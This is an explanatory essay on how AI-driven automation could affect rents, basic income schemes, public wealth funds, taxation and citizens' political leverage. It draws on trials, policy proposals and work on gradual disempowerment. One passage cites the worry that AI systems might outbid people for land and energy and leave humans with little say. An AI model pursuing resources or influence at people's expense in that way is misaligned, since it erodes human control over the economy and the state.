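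Suppose a village has 100 people with equal purchasing power, and the heads of two families own half the land each. If the share of land each person enjoys is the average of their share of ownership and their share of purchasing power, each owner enjoys 25.5 per cent (the average of 50 and 1), and each of the other 98 people enjoys 0.5 per cent. Even if everyone had robots and free electricity, each owner would still enjoy 51 times as much land as each of the others.

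Sharing out the land equally would fix this in the village, but elsewhere it can make people less equal overall. A widow with a large house and no pension may be about as well off as a young tenant with a good salary. If a reform gives him half of her house, land ownership becomes more equal, but he ends up better off than she is.

A society could also distribute a good in fixed supply without money, for example by giving everyone the same number of points to spend on weeks in seaside cabins. This gives everyone a fair chance at a week in August, but it doesn't add any cabins. And if the points can't be sold, someone who hates the sea can't exchange hers for something she wants.

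Song's model is theoretical, and all its numbers are synthetic rather than taken from a real economy. It assumes competition, so no company can use a patent to keep prices up. It has one good whose supply never grows, whereas high rents in real cities give builders a reason to add homes. People in the model always divide what they have left after buying machine-made goods in the same proportions, and they don't care what their neighbours have. The model also leaves out the job market. The arithmetic of who pays whom would still hold if many of these assumptions changed, but the predictions about rents might not.

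### Limits on consumption

Post-growth economists argue that a rich society should stop pursuing growth and aim to have enough. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) says that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated safe limits for pressures such as climate change, land conversion and nutrient pollution. Meanwhile, billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. O'Neill and colleagues think explosive growth from AI could be environmentally catastrophic.

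O'Neill and colleagues' case depends heavily on the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more. A factory that halves the energy used to make each product saves none if it then sells twice as many. They would therefore cap energy and material use, including through limits on data centres, or tax resource use heavily. They would also have communities decide together what counts as enough.

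Some reply that technology keeps loosening the limits. Helland and Tabarrok report that an average American strawberry farm grew 3,123 pounds an acre in 1950, while the most advanced indoor farm can now grow 125,000, about 40 times as much. But indoor farms need a lot of equipment and power, so part of the pressure moves from land to energy. O'Neill and colleagues note that more than 80 per cent of studies present AI as good for the environment, but object that most cover only single applications and leave out the effect on total consumption.

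Song's question about spending applies here too. People will not eat forty times as many strawberries, so better yields should free some land, but they might well take many more flights if flying became cheap. A cap works in both cases, because it limits resource use even if technology doesn't reduce it enough, and restricts people little if technology does. But a binding cap turns the right to use energy into another good in fixed supply, and whoever holds the permits collects the rent. Giving most permits to existing companies would make them richer, while sharing the permits equally would give everyone an income.

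### How to tell how post-scarce an economy is

A fair test of post-scarcity measures how many hours of human work and what share of its resources an economy needs to supply everyone with what every household needs, such as food, clothes, energy, transport, schooling, healthcare and a decent home. The less it needs of each, while staying within the environmental limits it accepts, the closer it is to post-scarcity. The test leaves out positional goods, because no economy could supply them to everyone.

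An economy can do well on both counts while many people don't have enough, so the test must also measure how many hours a week someone with no assets has to work to buy the basket. Suppose that person earns £30,000 a year for a 35-hour week, both before and after machines transform the economy.

| Yearly cost of the basket | Before | After, if rents rise | After, if rents stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
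| Machine-made goods and energy | £9,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Home | £8,000 | £15,000 | £8,000 |
| Care, teaching and other human services | £3,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Total | £20,000 | £20,000 | £13,000 |
| Hours of work a week | 23 | 23 | 15 |

If rents stay the same, she can live on what she earns in Keynes's fifteen-hour week. If they rise as in the middle column, she has to work as long as she did before, even though everything the machines make costs a ninth of its old price.

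## How people would be paid without wages

The woman in that table earns £30,000 from her job. If machines made her labour nearly worthless, she would need another source of income. *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* (Kuttner, 2026) retells a parable by the economist Wassily Leontief about an economy so automated that it employs only one person, who flips the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth and how everyone else would make a living.

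Five replacements for wages are proposed most often. A basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement and no means test. A social dividend is an equal payment to every citizen from the returns on publicly owned assets. A government could also give each person an account holding shares, provide free basic services such as housing and transport, or pay an income only to people who do something useful.

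### The price of a basic income

Paying everyone 25 per cent of average income would cost 25 per cent of national income. If average income is £60,000 a person, everyone would get £15,000 a year. That would buy the £13,000 basket of necessities in the table above but not the £20,000 one, so whether people could live on it depends a good deal on rents.

The treasury gets much of this money back. Suppose it pays for the scheme with a flat tax of 25 per cent on all other income. Someone with £20,000 pays £5,000 in tax and ends up £10,000 better off. Someone with £60,000 breaks even, and someone with £200,000 loses £35,000. Supporters often count only the money that moves from one person to another as the cost, which is much less than 25 per cent of national income. That is a fair measure of redistribution, but the person who breaks even still loses 25p of every extra pound she earns, in addition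 to the ordinary taxes for schools and hospitals. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts American taxes at around 25 per cent of output, so this tax would bring the total to about half unless the payment replaced existing pensions and benefits.

Means-testing doesn't avoid the problem. If a £15,000 benefit shrinks by 25p for each pound of other income, and income above £60,000 is taxed at 25 per cent, each person ends up with exactly as much as under the basic income, although the government's budget looks much smaller.

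A basic income leaves the machines with their present owners, who pay tax on what they earn. Recipients rely on each new government to keep collecting that tax and to raise the payment in line with prices.

### A fund that pays everyone

A social dividend is funded by income from assets instead of yearly taxes. A fund that earns 4 per cent a year after inflation, and pays it all out, has to be worth 25 times its yearly payment. To pay out a quarter of national income each year, it would have to be worth 6.25 times national income, or £375,000 a person in the example. In most rich countries, everything that people and their governments own, homes included, is worth roughly five to seven times national income, so the fund would have to own practically all of it.

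Actual funds are much smaller. Alaska set one up in 1976 to invest part of its oil revenue, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, less than 3 per cent of the average Alaskan's income. Norway's oil fund, the largest of its kind, held nearly 20 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, almost four times the country's yearly output. A 4 per cent return on that would be about 15 per cent of output. But Norway's rule is to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, and the money goes into the state budget, where it helps fund hospitals and pensions instead of a dividend.

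Norway had a great deal of oil and fewer than six million people. A country without oil would have to save. If it put 2 per cent of national income into a fund every year, reinvested the fund's entire 4 per cent annual return, and its economy grew by 2 per cent a year, the fund would take about a century to reach 6.25 times national income.

As machines take over more work, the public would need to own a smaller share of capital and land to fund the same payments. If capital and land earn 40 per cent of national income, a fund needs almost two-thirds of those earnings to pay out a quarter of national income. If capital and land earn 90 per cent, the fund needs only 28 per cent of the earnings. Shares in the machines may be very expensive by then, however, which is a reason to buy early. Korinek and Lockwood describe such a stake as a kind of insurance, because the fund's earnings rise as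 wages fall if AI replaces most workers. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but people still have wages.

A fund can invest badly, and politicians can spend it. In 2016 Alaska's governor, short of oil revenue, cut the dividend roughly in half.

### Shares, services and useful activity

Giving each person an account makes the money harder for politicians to reach. Korinek and Lockwood call this idea Universal Basic Capital. It would greatly change who owns capital, since the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* cites as a precedent the Homestead Act, under which the American government transferred 270 million acres of public land to settlers, at the expense of native peoples.

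People who own an asset can also sell it. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs at once for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but an account that nobody can sell is much like a social dividend. Each new baby would also need £375,000, from an inheritance or from the state.

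Free basic services can cost much less than cash payments to everyone, because people use them only when they need them. *Social Prosperity for the Future* (2017), from the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, estimated that providing social housing, meals, local transport and internet access in Britain would cost about £42 billion a year, or 2.3 per cent of output. Services also protect people from some price rises. If landlords raise rents when everyone starts to receive £15,000, tenants lose part of the payment, but a family in a free flat loses nothing. However, officials decide which services to provide, and these may not suit everyone. A bus pass doesn't help someone who lives far from a bus route, for example, and popular services tend to have queues.

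The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in 1996. People of working age would qualify by having a job, looking for one, studying, caring for children or elderly relatives, or volunteering regularly. People too old or too ill to do any of these things would get it anyway. Atkinson thought voters would never accept a payment with no conditions.

His scheme requires somebody to check people's claims. Suppose a man says he looks after his mother four days a week. If officials take his word for it, almost anyone can qualify and the scheme becomes little different from a basic income. If they send an inspector to his mother's house, the scheme becomes expensive and unpleasant. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek, which found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to do it, such as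 the routine it gives them or the friendships it creates for others.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who owns the machines | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Private owners | A later government lets it fall behind prices |
| Social dividend | Companies, out of their profits | The public, through a fund | Markets crash or politicians spend the fund |
| Capital accounts | Whoever funds the first deposit, then companies | Each person | People sell their shares |
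| Free basic services | Taxpayers | Private owners or the state | Queues, and services people don't want |
| Participation income | Taxpayers | Private owners | Checks are either intrusive or meaningless |

### Taxes that survive a fall in wages

Taxes on pay cannot support any of these schemes once there is little pay to tax. In a simple model, Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a tax on labour can raise:

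maximum revenue as a share of output = *s* / (1 + *e* × *s*)

Here *s* is the labour share and *e* measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. If *e* is 0.5 and labour's share is 60 per cent, the maximum is 46 per cent of output, at a tax rate of 77 per cent. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent, the maximum is 9.5 per cent. Once the share falls below about 29 per cent, no tax on labour can pay for a basic income worth a quarter of output, even if the government funds nothing else.

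Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to a tax on consumption. Under a 25 per cent consumption tax, £125 buys £100 of goods, so the tax takes a fifth of a person's spending power whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. If the rate stays the same over time, the tax gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving. A tax on the ordinary return from saving does, so fewer machines get built. A consumption tax on its own is hard on the poor, but combined with an equal payment to everyone it redistributes from rich to poor.

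Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 per cent to raise as much as all American taxes do now. By the same arithmetic, adding a basic income worth a quarter of output would raise the rate to 75 per cent. At such rates, a restaurant owner has a strong reason to take cash and keep no record, and a family has a reason to cook at home. Korinek and Lockwood expect evasion and untaxed housework to limit how high consumption taxes can go, and they allow a tax on ordinary returns to capital as a supplement once that limit is reached.

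Land is a better thing to tax because taxing it doesn't reduce the supply, and owners can't move it elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to other income that comes from scarcity, such as income from radio frequencies or unique data sets, and a monopolist's extra profits. If cheap machine-made goods push up rents, as they do in some of Song's simulations, a land tax would raise more just when the government needed it. In practice, it is hard to separate the value of a site from that of the house on it, or a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

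Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on compute is mostly a bad idea while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because it falls on the machines themselves. They prefer to tax AI services when households buy them, so a family would pay tax on its AI tutor, but a factory would pay none on the AI that schedules its deliveries. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that special taxes on AI can slow AI down or raise a lot of money but can hardly do both, because if people use much less AI, there is little left to tax.

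Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems act for themselves and use most of what they produce to expand. A consumption tax would miss all of that. They compare the problem to harvesting, since taking more now leaves a smaller stock to grow. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4 per cent. Under other assumptions the answer is 11 per cent. (Brookings, on its page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.)

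Some tax specialists see no need for any of this yet. In Fortune (2026), the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argued that the shares of income going to workers and owners have stayed roughly stable despite a century of labour-saving inventions. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) estimates that labour's share would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent within one year to reduce tax revenue. If it falls more slowly, growth makes up the loss. But avoiding a fall in revenue would not be enough to keep funding a payment set at a quarter of average income, because that payment has to grow as fast as the economy.

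### OpenAI's paper and the plans that followed

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich, and possibly "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). Unemployment benefits and wage insurance would rise automatically when job losses from AI passed a set level, and fall again when conditions settled (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*). The paper also backed trials of a 32-hour week.

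OpenAI acknowledged a risk that the gains would "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It does not say how large the fund would be, and it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

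Salvaggio (2026) treated the paper as advertising in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*. A former Senate staff member told Fortune (2026) that the ideas were "not wrong" but had been around for years, and that nobody had built the mechanisms to carry them out. Futurism objected that a fund would tie people's income to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could instead expand tested programmes such as unemployment insurance. The fund would also hold shares in other industries, which partly answers the objection, but a crash in AI shares would probably bring down many of the others.

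The Next Web compared the fund to Alaska's. Alaska already owned its oil, but the American public would have to acquire its AI shares. Gardels describes one way to do this, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere. Companies above a certain value would give the public shares worth 2.5 per cent of that value every year. If the levy applied only to shares still in private hands and the fund never sold any, the public would own about 22 per cent of these companies after ten years and about half after 27.

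Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of 18 June would take half of the largest American AI companies at once, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). Any company with $200 million in yearly AI sales would hand over the stake in shares instead of cash, Newsday reported. Sanders told the public to expect about $1,000 each a year, from a 5 per cent dividend on the $7 trillion fund, according to Fortune (2026). The arithmetic is correct, but $1,000 is only a little over 1 per cent of American output per head. Private shareholders would hold the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

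David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, called Bernie Sanders' plan for government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Kimball objected that a government with half the shares would never let an AI company fail (2026, *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*). This is a serious problem for any fund that holds a few large stakes. Norway reduces it by holding small stakes in thousands of foreign companies.

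Trump also showed interest in a public stake, although no legal mechanism for one existed (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). In July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake is worth $42.5 billion, and a 4 per cent return on it would pay each American about $5 a year. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want the government as a shareholder partly for protection against regulation.

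Public opinion is closer to Sanders's position than to OpenAI's. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies put half their shares into a public fund. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation takes a slower approach, offering to help test windfall taxes and public funds modelled on Norway's and Alaska's.

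### What people did with the cash

A leisure society is partly meant to reduce working hours, but many people worry that a basic income would lead everyone to stop working. The size of the fall matters because taxes on earnings would pay for the scheme until machine output could.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed American trial. Charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest incomes. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

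The people who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and 4.1 percentage points fewer of them were in the labour market. Their own incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,800 a year lower. Vivalt and colleagues describe these effects as moderate, at 5 or 6 per cent of the comparison group's hours and income. Partners cut their hours by about as much, so household earnings fell by 28 cents for every dollar received.

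People spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no increase in childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and no sign that people used the money to hold out for better jobs. The drop in work may be concentrated among the young. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no significant change in work among people over 30, while those under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, though the researchers regard comparisons between age groups as exploratory.

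A German trial found no fall in working hours. From June 2021, a charity paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. They were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. The German Institute for Economic Research, DIW Berlin, compared them with about 1,580 similar people and found that both groups worked around 40 hours a week throughout. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a drop of an hour a week, so it does not really contradict the American result.

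In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly set up an experiment in 295 villages. Every adult in 44 of them gets about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. Adults in 80 villages got the same amount for two years, those in another 71 got about $500 at once, and the remaining 100 villages got nothing. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee et al., 2023) found that after about two years people were working as much in total as before, but more of them were working for themselves instead of for others. A woman who picks someone else's tea because she has no savings can use the money to stock a stall. Cash can create work in villages like these, but is much less likely to do so in a city like Dallas.

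There have been many smaller American trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income?* (Economic Security Project, 2026), a review by supporters of such payments, covers more than 40 trials and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It bases this on substantial rises in full-time work in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes with relevant findings. But some of that evidence comes from participants' own accounts, and a rise in work among people who receive cash means little unless it is larger than the rise among people who don't. The result of the American trial with 3,000 people deserves more weight because that trial had a proper comparison group.

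### From a trial to a whole country

Someone who knows that the money will stop in three years is unlikely to give up a career, because they will need a job again afterwards. A payment of $1,000 a month adds up to $36,000 over three years, compared with $540,000 over 45 years. Vivalt and colleagues found that people spent nearly all the money as it arrived, so some of them may have behaved almost as if it would last. Even so, a permanent payment allows decisions that a temporary one doesn't, such as never training for a well-paid job.

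In the simple model of a worker choosing her hours, with the values used earlier (*s* at 1.5 and *k* at 1), a lifelong payment that added 40 per cent to her income would cut her hours by about 22 per cent, roughly four times the American result. A basic income of £15,000, paid for by a 25 per cent tax, would take someone on £30,000 from 35 hours a week to about 25. A three-year trial can't show whether the model exaggerates or people would respond much more strongly to a lifelong payment.

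Trials also give money to a few people among many who get none, so they miss effects that appear only when everyone gets it. A pub can replace one barman who drops his Friday shift, but if every barman in the city does the same, it has to raise pay or close on Fridays, and higher pay may tempt some of them back. Landlords can't charge a tenant more for being in a trial they don't know about, but they can raise everyone's rent if everyone has more money. Habits would change too, since a free Friday is worth more when friends have one.

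Charities and their donors funded these trials, so the recipients' taxes did not go up. In a national scheme, higher taxes on pay would also discourage work.

Alaska's dividend avoids most of these objections because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that it had no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but increased the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Employment probably held up partly because people spend the dividend in local shops, which then need more staff. But the payment is far too small to live on, and it comes from oil revenue instead of taxes on Alaskans' pay. No country has tried a permanent payment to everyone that is large enough to live on.

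### Rawls's surfers

Even if an unconditional income were affordable, many people would think it unfair. The American philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves". He suggested counting leisure as one of the goods that a just society shares out. On that view, a surfer who takes eight more hours of leisure a day than a full-time worker already has his share and can't also claim the worker's income.

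The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) and at greater length in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He imagined two people, Crazy and Lazy, who start with equal plots of land. Crazy wants to work hard and could use more land, while Lazy is happy with very little. If Lazy gives up his plot, Crazy should pay him for it. Lazy does no work for this money, but he isn't living off Crazy's labour, because Crazy is paying for Lazy's share of land that neither of them made. Van Parijs argued that people today inherit a huge amount in the same way, including land, technology and even good jobs, which are scarce and pay more than is needed to fill them. A basic income would give each person an equal share of the value of these things.

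The British philosopher Stuart White objected that land and inventions produce very little until people work with them, and that someone who enjoys the results while refusing to contribute exploits those who do the work. Van Parijs's case is weakest on good jobs, because it is odd for the surfer to ask for compensation for not having a job he doesn't want.

Automation strengthens Van Parijs's argument. If machines produced 99.9 per cent of output, as in the last row of the compute table, almost none of the surfer's income would come from anyone's labour. The dispute would then be about who deserves the machines' earnings, which their owners may not have worked for either. Rich heirs can already surf all day, and although Russell wanted to put them to work, most people who object to the surfer would not. The reciprocity objection keeps some of its force as long as there are unpleasant jobs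 that only people can do, because someone doing one, such as a nurse on a night shift, can reasonably object that the surfer never takes a turn.

### Countries that own few of the machines

A country can share out only the income it can tax or own. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other office jobs for foreign clients. If an American company's AI took over that work, the clients would pay the American company instead, and the Philippines would lose the wages, the tax on them and the workers' spending at local businesses. A Philippine consumption tax could still raise some money when local people bought AI services, but only from whatever income they had left. Korinek and Lockwood's advice about taxes is therefore much more useful to a country where the machines' owners live and spend their money.

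OpenAI's paper is mostly about the United States, although The Decoder notes that it calls for solutions that are "ultimately" global. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that AI could damage the tax bases of the vast majority of countries, and proposes a corporate tax that rises with profitability. The tax would build on the international minimum tax, which sets a floor of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. A shared minimum gives companies less reason to move their profits to tax havens. But under the present rules the money goes mainly to countries where a company has its headquarters, staff or buildings, so a country with only customers would get little. The plan also depends on US participation, but in January 2026 the countries behind the minimum tax agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main rules.

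Sharing income equally across the world would take transfers on a scale that no government has proposed. Average world income is roughly $14,000 a person, so even a payment worth a quarter of it would be about $3,500 a year, more than the average income in Kenya. If the payment were funded by a flat 25 per cent tax, the average American would pay about $19,000 a year more than she received. Rich countries now give about 0.3 per cent of national income in aid.

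A country with savings can also buy shares in the companies that own the machines. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians would receive some of the profits from AI even if Norway had no data centres. Most poor countries have no such savings, and the shares will cost more if AI succeeds.

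## Political power when the state does not need workers

Any income that replaces wages depends on somebody continuing to pay it. Until now, governments have had practical as well as moral reasons to look after their people, because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines provided the labour, tax revenue and military strength instead, the payments would depend only on goodwill and the law.

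### What people can withhold

Workers have power because they can refuse to work. A bakery whose bakers walk out has nothing to sell, so the owner listens to them even if he dislikes them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely for a similar reason. A country that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a large and willing army has to give soldiers something worth defending. In 1918, near the end of a war fought by millions of conscripts, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) adds that he thinks fear of revolution led rich countries to create pensions, unemployment insurance and public healthcare.

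If machines bake the bread, the bakery's owner loses nothing when people strike. If most tax comes from AI companies, people with no earnings can't hurt the treasury by refusing to pay. A police officer may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his cousin, but a government with armed drones would not need his cooperation. People would still have votes and legal rights, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them.

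Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the intelligence curse. The Intelligence Curse, their 2025 essay series, argues that governments and companies would stop investing in people who bring them no return. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

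Sharing out the machines' income could make people even more dependent on the state, because they would rely on it for a basic income instead of supplying it with taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore warn that redistribution solves the economic problem by giving the state economic leverage over its citizens.

Competition between countries may also discourage generosity, since a country that spends its AI taxes on its people could fall behind one that buys more computers. The Intelligence Curse gives an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons held power. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread. AI that only a few companies can afford to build would be more like bronze, keeping power in the hands of a few.

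This argument overstates how much people's political power depends on the state needing their work. Slave owners needed their slaves' work, but the slaves had almost no power over them. Workers gain power when they are needed and are also free to refuse work, organise and vote, and people could keep those freedoms after the jobs had gone.

Generosity would also cost very little. Rich countries already give aid to foreigners who can't vote in their elections. In the last row of the compute table, the same 0.3 per cent of national income would give everyone £90,000 a year. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy. If that raised prices enough, £90,000 would buy little.

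Much also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If some necessary work still needs people, the people who do it can still strike.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already rely on income that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, because most of their revenue is rent from a resource such as oil. Gray's *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States* summarises the usual theory that oil revenue makes the state independent of society, and that the state uses some of it to buy off demands for change.

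The theory does not settle how much a ruler will pay. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

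Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman during an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar. He could manage without taxing ordinary Omanis, but he needed to keep them from joining the rebels. So people can have leverage without being economically useful. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive advanced AI, because surveillance could find rebels early and autonomous weapons could defeat them.

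*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, wrongly names Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty". The error matters for the argument because the Gulf monarchies have kept citizens comfortable without depending on their taxes.

### The Gulf bargain

Gulf states provided for their citizens largely through government jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of working nationals in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads, and public employees in Arab countries say they are happier than private ones. Many young people preferred to wait for a government post rather than take a private job.

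Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf, and its economies could hardly run without them. They still have little power, because an employer can replace a builder who complains, and the builder may then have to go home. Citizens in quiet ministry jobs live well even though their work is barely needed, so citizenship evidently matters a great deal.

Gulf citizens have little control over their rulers. According to Tufts Now (2023), the political scientist Nimah Mazaheri argues that generous state benefits make people reluctant to change the system and often sceptical of democracy.

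The benefits were less secure than they looked. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments across the region cut subsidies on fuel, electricity and water. Krane, in *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East*, counts at least nine, including a few that started earlier. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain also introduced a 5 per cent sales tax. Saudis complained on social media, and the more cautious posted, without comment, pictures of the late King Abdullah, who was remembered for his generosity to the poor. Omanis picketed the oil ministry. Most of the governments responded with more repression.

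Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) reports Krane's conclusion that most Gulf citizens accepted the loss of cheap energy without demanding democracy. Krane concluded that cheap energy was only a "customary privilege", whereas scholars had described it as a right of citizenship that no Gulf ruler could safely withdraw.

But the rulers kept supporting people they no longer needed. Cheap fuel had encouraged so much consumption at home that it threatened the exports that paid for everything else. Krane also notes that none of the six Gulf monarchies raised energy prices during the long slump between 1986 and 2004. *The Political Economy of the Arab State* describes their welfare systems as still generous. In November 2026, Gulf governments were increasing subsidies and social aid because the conflict with Iran had pushed up food and energy prices,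 according to *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Đại Đoàn Kết.

The Gulf record therefore gives little support to the prediction that rulers will let unneeded citizens go hungry, but it shows how little recourse people have when the terms of state support change. Gengler (2016) argues that rulers can also win support more cheaply than through welfare, by stirring up distrust between communities and stressing threats to security.

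### Norway, Alaska and the pensioners

Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil in 1969. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. They also contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is rich in minerals and has some of the world's poorest people. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but less so of the research, which covers many countries.

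Norway is also an incomplete test. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, so its politicians still need people to work and pay tax.

Alaska is a closer match, since it abolished its income tax in 1980. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether to use some of the oil fund's earnings to balance the budget, 83 per cent said no. After the governor cut the dividend in 2016, his successor won office promising to restore it in full. Alaskans' votes have preserved the dividend, but the legislature went on paying less than the old formula required, and the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

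Retired people have done better. In the 2020 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. In Britain, governments have raised the state pension almost every year since the early 2010s by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent, but they froze most working-age benefits between 2016 and 2020. Usefulness to the economy does not explain this difference, because an unemployed thirty-year-old is more likely to work again than a pensioner.

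Pensioners have advantages that other non-workers might lack. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and many think pensioners have earned the money. Nobody could say that of someone who had never had a job. But if nearly everyone lived on a dividend, nearly everyone would have a reason to defend it. Votes can't always protect pensions, though. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because it was close to bankruptcy and its creditors insisted.

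Pensioners also vote in countries that still need workers, so we can't infer from their success whether voters would keep their influence if the state needed no workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI agents own assets through a new kind of company, assumes that people would keep the vote and could tax those assets. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue but decide less and less as politicians came to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret them.

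### Financially dependent spouses

A spouse with no income of their own also depends on one payer. Chan and colleagues cite research in which having their own income helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make women in happy marriages more likely to leave. Dependence also becomes harder to escape over time, because a woman who has spent twenty years at home has little recent work experience. When couples divorce after fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent.

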